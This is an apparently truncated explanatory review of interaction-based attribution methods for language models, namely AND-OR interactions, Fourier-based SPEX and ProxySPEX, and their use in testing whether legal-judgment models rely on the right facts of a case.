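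A small percentage of the possible interactions can still be a long list. One of Qin and colleagues' examples asks which of four animals does not lay eggs. Its 13 words, including the options, allow 16,384 AND and OR interactions, so the top 3% is about 490 terms and the top 5% about 820. With ten phrases, the top 3% is about 60 terms and the top 5% about 100. A list of 60 terms may summarize 1,024 scores well, but 490 interactions are too many for anyone to take in as a reason for choosing "dogs".

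The test also measures compression rather than prediction. The analyst computes the effects from all the scores, keeps the strongest, and checks how well they reproduce those same scores. A harder test would estimate the effects from some of the masked versions and use them to predict the scores of the rest.

Ren and colleagues argue that the discarded effects are mostly exactly zero, because adding and subtracting so many scores would rarely leave a tiny remainder by coincidence. In the legal study's assault case, however, the weak interactions had an average strength of 0.005, so they were not all zero. A good match may therefore depend partly on weak interactions cancelling each other out.

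### Masked text and the choice of baseline

All of these results rest on scores for prompts that no one would write. If a filler token replaces eight of a sentence's ten main words, the model's output may depend on the odd format as much as on the missing words. Ren and colleagues defend their conditions on the grounds that classifiers often receive partly hidden inputs. This assumption is natural for photographs, where one object regularly blocks another, but less so for text.

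Qin and colleagues acknowledge that every masking method has weaknesses. In images, for example, a uniform grey patch adds a new signal, and blurring leaves coarse shapes visible. For text, they argue that replacing a word with a dedicated mask token avoids the problem because it removes the word's meaning without adding anything artificial.

The tokens used for masking make this hard to accept. Most of the models have no dedicated mask token, so the researchers used the token for unknown words where one was available and a padding token otherwise. In most of the Qwen models, the padding token also marks the end of a text. A model that has learned to treat this token as a boundary may respond to a masked word as if a new document had begun. For four Qwen3 models (the base and instruct versions with 8 and 14 billion parameters), the researchers instead used a placeholder meant for images.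 Comparisons between sizes of Qwen3 therefore also compare different ways of masking.

The steady rise in average scores as more words become visible partly answers the objection, because it suggests that the models don't simply break down on masked text. However, the interactions depend on individual scores, and many of those can be unreasonable even when the average over 252 versions with five visible words is reasonable.

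Even a reasonable baseline is only one of several. Suppose an analyst explains "beginner" in the "green hand" sentence twice, using two baselines that give these invented scores:

| Words left visible | Score with baseline A | Score with baseline B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| "green" | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| "hand" | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| "green" and "hand" | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| **Effect of the pair** | **1.7** | **0.3** |

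The same model, given the same sentence, appears to rely on the idiom with baseline A but mainly on the separate words with baseline B. Both explanations match their scores perfectly, so universal matching can't show which is better.

Ren and colleagues' own analysis shows why this happens. They prove that, for a smooth function, the effect of a set is the sum of the Taylor expansion terms that involve every phrase in the set and no other phrases. A Taylor expansion describes a function around one point, here the baseline, so changing the baseline changes the terms. Training the baseline, as the legal study does, selects one point but doesn't remove this dependence.

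Dividing the text into phrases raises a similar worry. Ren and colleagues report that enlarging the image patches from 3×3 to 7×7 pixels hardly affected sparsity in a network that recognises handwritten digits. This suggests that the number of salient interactions doesn't depend much on how the input is divided, but it doesn't show whether the division affects which interactions are salient.

### Other ways to divide the same score

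Researchers have proposed several other interaction indices, and they can give different answers even when the phrases, the baseline and the scores are identical. The Shapley-Taylor index, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, lets the analyst set a maximum order k. Below that order, it equals the Harsanyi dividend. At order k, it also includes a share of every larger interaction:

I_ST(T) = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖T} I(S ∪ T) / C(|S| + k, k), for |T| = k

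Suppose a model recognises "take it easy" only from the full idiom, so the score is 3 when all three words are visible and 0 otherwise. The table below compares three ways of dividing the 3 points. The last column adds up the effects of the words and pairs that remain when "easy" is masked. The true score in that case is 0.

| Method | Each word | Each pair | All three words | Total for "take it" |
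|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi dividend | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor index, k = 2 | 0 | 1 | – | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1 | – | – | 2 |

Each row accounts for the full 3 points, but only the Harsanyi dividend also gives the right score for the masked version. Ren and colleagues emphasise this advantage and show that the Shapley value, the Shapley-Taylor index and another Shapley-based interaction index are all weighted sums of Harsanyi dividends, so in that sense the dividends are more basic. The Shapley-Taylor index can't represent the idiom as a three-word unit unless the analyst raises k to 3.

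A maximum order guarantees a short explanation. For ten phrases and k = 2, there are 55 numbers, even if most of the 1,023 effects are not small. Faith-Shap, an index by Che-Ping Tsai and colleagues, also leaves out very high orders. An analyst who wants a rough guide to which words interact could reasonably prefer such an index, while someone who wants to account for the masked scores has good reason to use the dividend.

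The uniqueness of the dividend is a weaker argument for the current method, which also uses OR interactions, because the uniqueness result covers only AND interactions. When both types are used, the analyst chooses a decomposition for its simplicity, which may not reflect how the model works.

Ren and colleagues also reply that the same interactions should recur across inputs. They argue that if every input had its own salient interactions, the network would have to encode an enormous number of patterns. This makes recurrence plausible but doesn't prove it, since a network with billions of parameters may well encode that many. Whether interactions recur is an empirical question, and the evidence so far, from similar sentences and from pairs of models, shows partial overlap.

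### Matching the scores and describing the computation

Qin and colleagues conclude from universal matching that interactions are the inference patterns that make up the model's internal logic. Chen and colleagues are more careful and write that the property "partially guarantees" that each interaction can roughly count as a pattern the model uses. Even this weaker claim goes beyond what the mathematics supports, because two systems can produce the same scores in different ways.

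Suppose one program stores "green hand" in a list of idioms and adds 1.7 to the score for "beginner" when it finds both words. Another has no such list, but assigns each word a number and multiplies the two, which happens to give 1.7. If both programs give the same score on each of the four masked versions, they have identical interactions. To fix the idiom, an engineer would have to edit a list entry in the first program and change a multiplication in the second.

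Researchers would have to look inside a language model to show that it contains something corresponding to an interaction. They could search for components that become active only when both words in a pair are present, then switch those components off to see whether the pair's effect disappears.

Qin and colleagues do compare interactions with the model's internal states, though for a different purpose. They made small changes to the format of a prompt and measured the resulting changes in the interactions and in the last layer's hidden state, the list of numbers from which the model computes its next word. Almost all the fine-tuned models had more stable interactions than their base versions, but in 8 of 15 pairs the base version had more stable hidden states, as measured by cosine similarity. Qin and colleagues conclude that hidden-state similarity is too coarse a measure. That may be true,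 since much of a hidden state has little bearing on a particular answer, but the comparison doesn't support the idea that interactions track what happens inside the model.

Universal matching is also limited to masked versions of one prompt. The interactions for "he is a green hand" determine the score for every subset of those words, but they don't predict what the model would do with "he is a new hand" or with the same sentence in a longer story. An explanation of the model's internal logic should help predict its behavior in such cases.

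Ren and colleagues write that it is hard to call interactions the ultimate explanation of a network. They list how to use interactions to distinguish memorisation from logical reasoning as an open problem. A model that had memorised an answer and a model that had worked it out would have the same interactions if they gave the same scores on every masked version of a prompt.

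## How can the method handle long inputs?

Each extra input phrase doubles the number of masked versions, so 10 phrases require 1,024 model runs, 20 require about a million, and 100 require about 10^30. At a hundred runs per second, 20 phrases would take about three hours and 100 phrases about 4 × 10^20 years. The size of the optimisation problem that splits the scores grows just as fast.

An analyst can reduce the number of model runs by limiting the order of the effects. The AND effect of a pair depends on only four scores, so computing every AND effect up to order 2 among 100 phrases would take 5,051 runs. Going up to order 3 would take 166,751 runs, and going up to order 5 would take about 79 million. The number of combinations grows in the same way for indices with a maximum order, such as Faith-Shap, and researchers have mostly used them on inputs of 20 phrases or fewer.

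### Selecting and grouping phrases

The AND-OR studies keep the number of phrases small instead. In an appendix to the legal study, Chen and colleagues write that 10 to 12 phrases are typically enough for an effective analysis. When experts don't choose the phrases, they suggest ranking the words with an attribution method such as LIME and keeping the most important ones, or using whole sentences or paragraphs as input phrases. They justify analyzing only selected parts of the input by citing evidence that language models attend to only a few regions of it. In their fine-tuning study, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the computation grows exponentially with the number of words analyzed and point to approximation algorithms, but their own experiments use a sample of words from each prompt.

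Analyzing only selected phrases means the method can't find a spurious cue in the text left as background. The opening phrase of the assault case, for example, includes the date "December 22, 2013", but only the word "morning" from that phrase was among the ten selected. If the model associated the date with a particular charge, the date's influence would end up in the starting score and in the effects of the selected phrases. Universal matching would still hold, so the analyst would get no warning. Experts tend to select the phrases that ought to matter, so this is a serious gap in a method meant to catch models that are right for the wrong reasons.

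Random selection avoids that bias but covers little of the text. If an analyst repeatedly draws ten words from a 100-word prompt, a given pair of words appears in fewer than 1% of the draws. The analyst would need about 110 draws on average, or some 113,000 runs, to include that pair once.

Selection by attribution can instead discard a word that matters a lot in combination with another. Suppose a word lowers the score by 1 on its own, but its interaction with another word adds 2. Its Shapley value is −1 + 2/2 = 0, so an attribution filter would discard it.

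Grouping words into larger units keeps the whole text in the analysis but hides the structure inside each unit. If "the film is not bad" is a single unit, the explanation can't show whether the model combined "not" with "bad". Long documents also still have too many masked versions to test, since 50 sentences produce about 10^15 even when each sentence is one unit.

### The score as a sum of Fourier terms

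Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, take a different approach. Their algorithm, whose name is short for Spectral Explainer, handles about 1,000 input phrases without a preliminary selection. It relies on the assumption that only a few interactions matter, but it describes them with a Fourier transform for yes-or-no variables:

v(x_S) = Σ_{T ⊆ N} (−1)^{|S ∩ T|} · F(T)

F(T) = (1 / 2^n) · Σ_{S ⊆ N} (−1)^{|S ∩ T|} · v(x_S)

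S is the set of visible phrases, and F(T) is the Fourier coefficient of the set T. The formula adds F(T) when an even number of the phrases in T are visible and subtracts it when an odd number are. Unlike an AND effect, a Fourier coefficient contributes to every masked version, and only its sign varies between versions.

For the invented "green hand" scores of 0, 0.2, 0.1 and 2.0, the two descriptions are:

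| Set | AND effect | Fourier coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.575 |
| "green" | 0.2 | −0.525 |
| "hand" | 0.1 | −0.475 |
| "green" and "hand" | 1.7 | 0.425 |

When only "green" is visible, the Fourier terms correctly sum to 0.575 + 0.525 − 0.475 − 0.425 = 0.2. Fourier terms are harder to interpret than AND effects because people don't usually think of a sentence in terms of odd and even numbers of words.

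These coefficients are easier to estimate than AND effects. Each coefficient is an average over all the masked versions, so random errors in the scores tend to cancel, whereas the errors in an AND effect accumulate as its order rises. Kang and colleagues write that an earlier algorithm, which searched for AND effects directly, failed in practice because it amplified noise.

The choice of description also affects how many terms the explanation needs. An AND interaction over k phrases with an effect of 1 becomes 2^k Fourier coefficients, one for every subset of the phrases, each of size 2^−k. If the full idiom "take it easy" has an effect of 3 and its parts have none, the Fourier description contains eight coefficients of size 3/8. A ten-phrase AND interaction with an effect of 1 becomes 1,024 coefficients of about 0.001, which are too small to find. An OR interaction also produces a coefficient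 for every subset of its phrases. Conversely, one Fourier coefficient over k phrases becomes 2^k AND terms, the largest of which is 2^k times the size of the coefficient.

Sparsity in one description therefore doesn't guarantee sparsity in the other. Kang and colleagues cite the sparsity results of Ren and colleagues to support their approach, but those results concern AND effects. They extend to Fourier coefficients only if the salient AND interactions have low orders. Fifty AND interactions of order 3 produce at most 351 Fourier coefficients, about a third as many as a single AND interaction of order 10.

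### How SPEX finds the large coefficients

An input with 1,000 phrases has 2^1000 Fourier coefficients, so no algorithm can check them one by one. SPEX chooses its masks so that it can find the large coefficients from a small number of scores.

It begins with a random table of 0s and 1s that has eight rows and one column for each phrase. Adding rows together in every possible combination, with 1 + 1 counted as 0, gives 2^8 = 256 masks. Nearly all of them leave about half of the phrases visible. The analyst runs the model on these masks and applies the Fourier transform to the 256 scores, which gives 256 numbers:

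U(j) = Σ_{T : M·T = j} F(T)

M is the random table, and T is here a column of 0s and 1s that marks the phrases in the set. Each U(j) is the sum of all the coefficients whose T gives j when multiplied by M. In effect, the masks sort the 2^1000 coefficients into 256 bins and give the total of each bin. If only a few coefficients are large, many bins will contain just one large coefficient.

A bin's total gives the approximate size of that coefficient but doesn't identify its set of phrases. To find the set, SPEX repeats the 256 masks with certain phrases flipped from visible to masked or from masked to visible. Flipping phrase 17 reverses the sign of every coefficient whose set includes phrase 17 and doesn't change the others. If the bin's total changes sign, phrase 17 belongs to the set.

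Testing each phrase separately would take 1,000 repetitions. SPEX instead flips groups of phrases, following a BCH code, which engineers use to correct errors in transmitted messages. A coefficient changes sign if its set contains an odd number of the flipped phrases, so each repetition provides one piece of information about the set. For inputs of 467 to 973 phrases, 50 flip patterns are enough. Small coefficients in the same bin add noise that can make some signs wrong.

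In Kang and colleagues' experiments, the basic decoder is guaranteed to identify a set if its order plus the number of wrong signs is at most five. It can therefore handle three wrong signs for an interaction of order 2, but none for one of order 5. A refined decoder gives less weight to signs that are hard to read and can sometimes identify sets beyond this limit, but five is still roughly the highest order that SPEX can find with these settings.

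SPEX uses three random tables, each of which sorts the coefficients into bins differently. When it decodes a coefficient, it subtracts that coefficient's estimated contribution from its bin in each table. This may leave another large coefficient alone in a bin, so that SPEX can decode it in the next round. SPEX ends up with a short list of coefficients that can be used to predict the score for any masked version of the prompt.

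For 467 to 973 phrases, the procedure takes 3 tables × 256 masks × 51 versions (the original and 50 patterns of flips), or 39,168 runs. The total rises slowly with length, from 31,488 runs for 100 phrases to 43,008 for 1,000. Using four rows per table instead of eight cuts the total to one sixteenth, but the coefficients then share only 16 bins per table. The masks don't depend on earlier results, so all the runs can happen in parallel.

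SPEX has no advantage for the ten-phrase prompts used in most AND-OR studies. With eight rows per table, it uses 16,128 runs for such a prompt, which has only 1,024 masked versions. It begins to save runs at 15 phrases.

### How well SPEX predicts masked scores

Kang and colleagues tested the algorithm on three datasets. The first contains 160 film reviews of different lengths, which a version of the small language model DistilBERT classified as positive or negative. The other two, HotpotQA and DROP, contain 100 questions each, which Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered. HotpotQA questions draw on several Wikipedia articles, and DROP questions involve operations such as addition or counting with facts from a paragraph. For the questions, the researchers replaced the log-odds with a score based on perplexity, which measures how improbable the original answer is under the model.

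They measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average score. For each example, they compared the predictions with the model's scores on 10,000 random masks. This tests prediction as well as compression, unlike the reconstruction tests in the AND-OR studies.

The table shows selected results. The single-phrase column shows the better of LIME and Banzhaf values, which both give each phrase one number. The last column shows the best index that considers every combination up to a fixed order, where the researchers could compute one.

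| Dataset | Input phrases | Coefficients found | SPEX | Best single-phrase method | Best index covering all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 370 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews | 32–63 words | 150 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Film reviews | 256–511 words | 100 | 0.76 | 0.62 | – |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 | – |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 77 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
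| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 36 | 0.55 | 0.48 | – |
| HotpotQA | 16–31 sentences | 96 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 | – |

SPEX beats single-phrase attribution in every group, so interactions help to predict the scores. Kang and colleagues report a gain of up to 20% for large inputs, which matches the relative improvement in R² from 0.59 to 0.71 for the longest reviews. Across all the groups with at least 64 phrases, including those not shown here, the gain in R² ranges from 0.04 to 0.24. When inputs are short enough to consider every combination, the older indices do about as well as SPEX and sometimes better. SPEX also works on longer inputs, where those indices need too much computation.

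An R² of 0.55 leaves nearly half of the variation in the scores unexplained. This fit may be good enough to find some important combinations, but it is far from universal matching. The long DROP paragraphs are a better test than the longest film reviews, because the standard version of DistilBERT accepts at most 512 tokens. Unless the researchers worked around this limit, most words in a 1,500-word review couldn't have affected the score.

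SPEX finds fewer coefficients as the inputs get longer. This is probably because the number of bins stays the same while the number of coefficients in them grows, which makes small coefficients harder to detect. It seems unlikely that a model uses fewer combinations of words in a long review than in a short one. For reviews of 8 to 15 words, SPEX kept 37% of all possible coefficients on average, so the Fourier description of short texts wasn't very sparse.

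R² also gives little weight to AND interactions among many phrases. Only about one in a thousand random masks leaves all ten phrases in a given set visible. An AND interaction that has an effect of 3, enough to multiply the odds of an answer by 20, but involves ten phrases therefore contributes about as much to the variation in scores as a single word with an effect of 0.19. An explanation could miss such an interaction and still have a high R².

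If each word in a 1,000-word prompt has an even chance of staying visible, nearly every random mask keeps between 450 and 550 words. The R² therefore measures an explanation's accuracy on texts missing about half their words, which may not reflect its accuracy on the intact prompt. Kang and colleagues partly address this with a second test, using each explanation to choose a few phrases to remove from the complete prompt. For long inputs, removing the phrases chosen by SPEX changed the score more than removing those chosen by single-phrase methods.

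### Fewer runs with a proxy model

Tens of thousands of runs are practical for a small model but take a lot of compute for a large one. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number by training a proxy model that takes little compute to predict the language model's scores. The proxy is trained on ordinary random masks instead of the structured ones SPEX requires.

The proxy consists of gradient-boosted decision trees. A tree might first split the masked versions by whether "not" is visible, then split each group by whether "bad" is visible, and predict the average score in each final group. Boosting adds hundreds or thousands of such trees, fitting each one to the errors left by the earlier trees.

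The Fourier coefficients of a tree follow exactly from its structure. Suppose a tree splits on phrase j, and the branches for j masked and j visible have coefficients F_0 and F_1. The coefficients of the whole tree are then:

F(T) = ( F_0(T) + F_1(T) ) / 2

F(T ∪ {j}) = ( F_0(T) − F_1(T) ) / 2

For example, if a tree predicts 0 when "not" is masked and 2 when it is visible, its coefficients are 1 for the empty set and −1 for {not}. The algorithm computes each tree's coefficients from the ends of the branches upwards, then adds up the results for all the trees. It keeps the largest coefficients and can re-estimate them by regression on the language model's actual scores. About 200 coefficients are enough to preserve nearly all of the proxy's accuracy.

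Butler and colleagues chose trees because the large Fourier coefficients in language models tend to be nested, meaning that if a set has a large coefficient, its subsets usually do too. To measure this, they took the k largest coefficients of a model's score. For each set, they calculated what share of its subsets with one phrase fewer were also among the k largest, then averaged these shares. For example, if the four largest coefficients belong to the empty set, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}, the first three sets each score 1. The set {1, 3} scores 1/2 because {1} is on the list but {3} is not, so the average is 7/8. For 20 examples each from the film reviews and an image-captioning task, the average was always above 80%.

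Nesting helps because a tree splits on one phrase at a time. If "not" and "bad" each affect the average score on their own, the tree can split on one and then detect their joint effect. Without these separate effects, the tree has no basis for choosing its first split.

However, the nesting may come partly from the Fourier description. One AND interaction among three phrases produces large coefficients for all subsets of those phrases, so it would get a perfect nesting score even if no pair or single phrase had an AND effect of its own. Single phrases also raise the average, because each one counts as fully nested whenever the empty set is on the list. The result is a good reason to use trees, but it doesn't show that language models build complex combinations out of simpler ones.

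The experiments used far fewer runs than SPEX normally needs. Butler and colleagues set the number at α · n · log₂(n), with α equal to 2, 4, 6 or 8, which gives these budgets:

| Dataset | Input phrases | Examples | Runs with α = 2 | Runs with α = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 256–512 words | 20 | 4,096–9,216 | 16,384–36,864 |
| DROP | 256–512 words | 50 | 4,096–9,216 | 16,384–36,864 |
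| HotpotQA | 64–128 sentences | 50 | 768–1,792 | 3,072–7,168 |
| MS-COCO (captioned images) | 60–85 image patches and words | 50 | about 700–1,100 | about 2,800–4,400 |

DistilBERT scored the reviews, and CLIP, a model that matches images with text, scored the captioned images. For question answering, the paper's main text names Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for HotpotQA and Llama-3-8B-Instruct for DROP, but its appendix names Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for both.

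Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with LASSO, a regression that gives each phrase a single weight and pushes small weights to zero. Across the four datasets, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful on average, measured by R² on 1,000 new masks per example. Its lead grew with the number of runs, because LASSO stopped improving once it had estimated the effects of individual phrases. SPEX was competitive with LASSO only when the number of runs was larger.

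For the film reviews and the captioned images, ProxySPEX matched the accuracy of SPEX with about a tenth of the model runs. It was only about three times faster for DistilBERT and five times faster for CLIP, because fitting the trees also takes time. The speedup should be larger for big language models, where the runs take up most of the time.

The trees did poorly on an artificial function made of ten random Fourier terms, each over five phrases, with no large coefficients for smaller sets. Each term raises or lowers the score depending on whether an odd or even number of its phrases is visible, a pattern that is probably rare in natural text. AND interactions over many phrases are a more realistic problem. They are nested, but each of their coefficients gives a weak signal, and few random masks leave all their phrases visible.

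ProxySPEX can also analyse parts of a model instead of parts of a prompt. Butler and colleagues applied it to the 96 attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) in three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They switched off random sets of heads 5,000 times and recorded the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice history questions, which took about two and a half hours on one graphics processor. When they used the interactions to choose which heads to remove, the model lost less accuracy than when they used LASSO. This is a step towards explaining what happens inside a model, but it doesn't link particular heads to combinations of words in a prompt.

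*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) presents ProxySHAP, a successor to ProxySPEX. Both methods fit boosted trees to the scores of masked inputs. ProxySPEX then extracts Fourier coefficients from the trees, discards the small ones and converts the rest into the desired interaction index, while ProxySHAP computes the index directly from the trees. For interactions up to order 3, the direct calculation is faster once the trees have been fitted, but it doesn't by itself reduce the number of language-model runs.

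### Converting Fourier terms to AND and OR effects

An analyst who has the Fourier coefficients can convert them to AND or OR effects without running the model again:

I_and(T) = (−2)^{|T|} · Σ_{S ⊇ T} F(S)

I_or(T) = −(−2)^{|T|} · Σ_{S ⊇ T} (−1)^{|S|} · F(S), for non-empty T

In the "green hand" example, the AND effect of the pair is 4 × 0.425 = 1.7, and the effect of "green" is −2 × (−0.525 + 0.425) = 0.2. The AND formula assigns the whole score to AND interactions, and the OR formula, which Butler and colleagues derived, assigns it to OR interactions. Neither formula gives the mixture of AND and OR interactions sought in the AND-OR studies.

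Finding a mixture of AND and OR effects would still take an optimisation like the one in those studies. It could be manageable for a short list of coefficients, since 200 coefficients of order 5 or less involve at most 6,400 subsets. The analyst could restrict the effects to those subsets and look for the split with the smallest total strength. Neither SPEX nor ProxySPEX includes this step, so they don't simply speed up AND-OR extraction.

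Butler and colleagues already convert the Fourier terms to AND effects to find the phrases whose removal would change the score most. They give each effect a variable that equals 1 when all its phrases are visible and 0 otherwise. This turns the search into a linear integer program, a standard type of optimisation problem that existing software can solve. The same coefficients also yield Shapley values and several other indices, so an analyst can compare attributions without running the model again.

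The converted effects describe the approximation, not the language model. They match the approximation's scores exactly, so if its R² is 0.55, they have the same errors. The conversion can also make these errors larger. An error of 0.01 in a coefficient of order 5 becomes an error of 0.32 in the AND effect of the same five phrases. The AND effect of a smaller set adds up the coefficients of every larger set that contains it, including those that the algorithm missed.

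AND effects are especially uncertain for long prompts. In a 500-word prompt, the AND effect of {green, hand} depends on texts with at most two visible words, but SPEX and ProxySPEX learn almost entirely from texts with about 250. The Banzhaf interaction index, which averages over contexts, suits these methods better. It equals (−2)^{|T|} · F(T), so it depends on only one Fourier coefficient.

Calculating the effects of all the sets takes exponentially many runs, but measuring the AND effect of a single pair of words takes only four, however long the prompt is. Four more runs with the rest of the prompt visible would show whether the two words still have a joint effect in context. SPEX or ProxySPEX could therefore suggest which combinations to examine, and an analyst could check the most important ones on the language model itself.

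## Do legal judgments by language models rest on the right facts?

Tests of legal language models usually check whether a model names the correct charge. A model can pass for bad reasons, such as by answering "assault" whenever a case mentions a weapon. In their legal study, Chen and colleagues use interactions to look for such reasons behind correct verdicts. Legal experts mark which phrases in a case may count towards the verdict. The researchers then calculate how much of the model's interaction strength fits those markings, and conclude that more than half does not.

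### Models, cases and annotators

The four models have 7 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Qwen2.5-14B-Base and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B are general-purpose models. SaulLM-7B-Instruct is a legal model trained on English texts, and BAI-Law-13B is a legal model trained on Chinese texts.

The researchers took 100 cases from each of five datasets. Three are Chinese: CAIL2018, a large collection of criminal cases for predicting judgments; LeCaRD, for finding similar cases; and LEVEN, for detecting events in legal texts. The other two are English and come from larger benchmarks. One contains European Court of Human Rights cases from LexGLUE, and the other is the Learned Hands Crime task from LegalBench. In this comparison, the researchers tested the legal models only on cases in their own language, which left 15 combinations of model and dataset.

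Chen and colleagues ask for the charge against the defendant in their prompt, which is an odd fit for the two English datasets. The European Court of Human Rights decides whether a state has violated someone's rights, so its cases have no defendant to charge. The Learned Hands texts are posts by people describing a legal problem. The researchers don't explain what counted as the verdict in either dataset.

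Experts looked for straightforward, uncontroversial cases, and the researchers analysed only those that the model had judged correctly. For some examples, the researchers also inserted words that should make no difference to the charge, such as descriptions of the defendant's anger.

The study leaves out wrong verdicts. This selection favours the models, so a poor result is more worrying than it would be on hard cases. However, it also means the study can't show whether models rely more on bad grounds when they get the charge wrong, as we would expect if bad grounds lead to errors.

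Two lawyers with more than ten years of experience chose the ten phrases in each case. A group of 16 legal experts and volunteers then labelled every phrase by majority vote. Three of them had each been criminal trial judges for more than eight years.

### Which effects count as reliable

The annotators use three labels. A relevant phrase gives a direct reason for the verdict. An irrelevant phrase gives background, such as the time of day. A forbidden phrase states an important fact that shouldn't affect the verdict on this defendant, usually because it describes what someone else did.

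The study's main example needs all three. Andy and Bob deceive Charlie, and the three argue. Andy chases Charlie with an axe and bites him, injuring him slightly. Bob then hits Charlie with a shovel and kills him. The model has to name the charge against Andy, and the correct answer is assault.

| Label | Phrases, with the number of annotators out of 16 who chose the label |
|---|---|
| Relevant | "chased" (14), "with an axe" (15), "bit" (15), "slightly injured" (16) |
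| Irrelevant | "morning" (16), "had an argument" (13) |
| Forbidden | "hit" (13), "with a shovel" (16), "injuring" (16), "death" (15) |

The labels determine the reliable part R of each interaction effect I:

R_and(S) = I_and(S) if S contains a relevant phrase and no forbidden phrase; otherwise 0

R_or(S) = I_or(S) · (number of relevant phrases in S) / |S|

An AND effect is therefore either entirely reliable or entirely unreliable. The effect of {bit, with a shovel} is entirely unreliable because it disappears without the phrase about Bob's shovel. An OR effect of the same two phrases is half reliable because either phrase can produce it alone. For this reason, Chen and colleagues divide OR effects equally among their phrases, as the Shapley value does.

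The reliable ratio is the strength of the reliable parts as a share of the total, counting only salient interactions:

reliable ratio = ( Σ |R_and(S)| + Σ |R_or(S)| ) / ( Σ |I_and(S)| + Σ |I_or(S)| )

These rules can count an effect as reliable even when it involves a fact that should not matter. An AND effect of {morning, bit} counts as fully reliable, although a verdict that depends on a bite having happened in the morning is plainly wrong. In the robbery case that Chen and colleagues use to study occupational bias, a set containing the victim's occupation counts as reliable because it also contains "belongings".

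The ratio also ignores whether an effect is positive or negative. In another of the study's cases, a man dies after a fist fight, and the phrase reporting his death lowers one model's score for the correct charge by 0.39. The effect counts as reliable even though it pushes the model away from the right answer. *Alignment Between the Decision-Making Logic of LLMs and Human Cognition* (2024), an early version of the study, acknowledges that reliable interactions "may not always be correct".

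### Andy's charge and Bob's shovel

Chen and colleagues tested two models on Andy's case. BAI-Law read it in Chinese and answered "intentional injury", while SaulLM read an English translation and answered "assault". They regard both answers as correct under the respective country's law. These are the effects they quote in the text:

| Interaction | Counts as | SaulLM | BAI-Law |
|---|---|---|---|
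| AND {slightly injured} | reliable | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| AND {bit} | reliable | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| OR {bit, slightly injured} | reliable | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| AND {death} | unreliable | −1.04 | −0.43 |
| AND {with a shovel} | unreliable | 0.93 | not quoted |
| AND {injuring} | unreliable | 0.19 | not quoted |

For SaulLM, the three reliable effects have a combined strength of 0.90, compared with 3.06 for all six quoted effects, which would give a reliable ratio of 29%. When all the salient effects are included, the ratio is 41.5% for SaulLM and 44.5% for BAI-Law, so the six quoted effects understate SaulLM's ratio.

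The two strongest effects both come from facts about Bob. Chen and colleagues conclude that SaulLM has memorised links between charges and sensitive words, such as those for weapons, without identifying who did what. The numbers fit this explanation. A shovel used as a weapon raises the score for assault, and a death lowers it, presumably because it suggests a homicide charge instead.

But these two effects have opposite signs. The three unreliable effects add up to +0.08 and the three reliable ones to +0.90, so on these figures nearly all of the net support for "assault" comes from what Andy did. The paper's diagram of the case includes many more effects, which add up to roughly +2.2 for the reliable parts and +1.0 for the unreliable parts. About two thirds of the net support is therefore reliable, compared with 41.5% of the strength.

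The two figures suit different purposes. The net figure hides mistakes that offset each other in this case but may not in the next. If Bob had used a shovel without killing anyone, for example, nothing would offset the 0.93. The ratio based on strength reveals this risk, but it is a poor measure of how far Bob's actions changed the model's verdict on Andy.

The gap of three percentage points between the two models is also no reason to prefer BAI-Law, because the models process different languages, gave different answers, and were each compared with their own trained baseline.

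### Results across models and datasets

Chen and colleagues plot the average reliable ratio for each model and dataset and report that neither the two legal models nor the general ones had enough reliable effects. They say that more than half of the interactions were unreasonable or incorrect grounds for the verdict, but the ratio measures the strength of the interactions, not their number.

The individual cases vary a great deal. These are the published ratios for cases that don't involve a change of occupation:

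| Case | Potentially misleading content | SaulLM | BAI-Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andy bites Charlie, Bob kills him | Another defendant's acts | 41.5% | 44.5% |
| A punch leaves a man in a coma | Emotions | 76.9% | 77.0% |
| Fatal attack with a kitchen knife | Emotions | 66.1% | 87.1% |
| Fraud on a man who wants easy money | Emotions and character | 35.3% | 48.5% |
| Theft through a victim's phone | Emotions and character | 38.1% | 32.6% |
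| Fatal fist fight | The victim's acts | 67.8% | 64.1% |
| A thief whose victim stabs him | The victim's acts | 63.7% | 31.9% |
| Fraud on a man with a criminal record | The victim's record | 52.5% | 42.2% |

Half of these 16 ratios are above 50%, and their average is 54%. The ratios look slightly better than the overall result, which is surprising because Chen and colleagues chose the cases to illustrate flaws. The difficult cases also differ between models. In the case of the stabbed thief, for example, SaulLM's ratio is twice BAI-Law's.

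For four combinations of a general model and a dataset, Chen and colleagues add up the interaction strength at each order and find that most of it is at low orders. If strength were spread evenly over all possible sets of phrases, it would be concentrated at the middle orders instead, because ten phrases allow only 10 sets of one phrase and 45 pairs, but 252 sets of five.

They interpret the result as guesswork from a few local cues rather than an analysis of all the facts, and say it challenges the idea that language models reason in long chains. But a simple assault case may not require anything more complicated. "Bit" and "slightly injured" are enough to establish the charge against Andy, and a good lawyer would also ignore most of the other phrases.

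The early version of the study treats low order as a good sign. According to *Alignment Between the Decision-Making Logic of LLMs and Human Cognition*, a well-trained legal model tends to use low-order interactions, while an overfitted one (a model that has learned accidental details of its training data) relies more on high-order ones. It criticises BAI-Law for using higher orders than SaulLM. If low order is also taken as evidence of shallow guessing, almost any distribution counts against the model.

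The remaining finding is that positive and negative effects largely cancel. The table gives the share that cancelled:

| Dataset | Qwen | DeepSeek | BAI-Law | SaulLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIL2018 | 78.0% | 82.5% | 62.7% | – |
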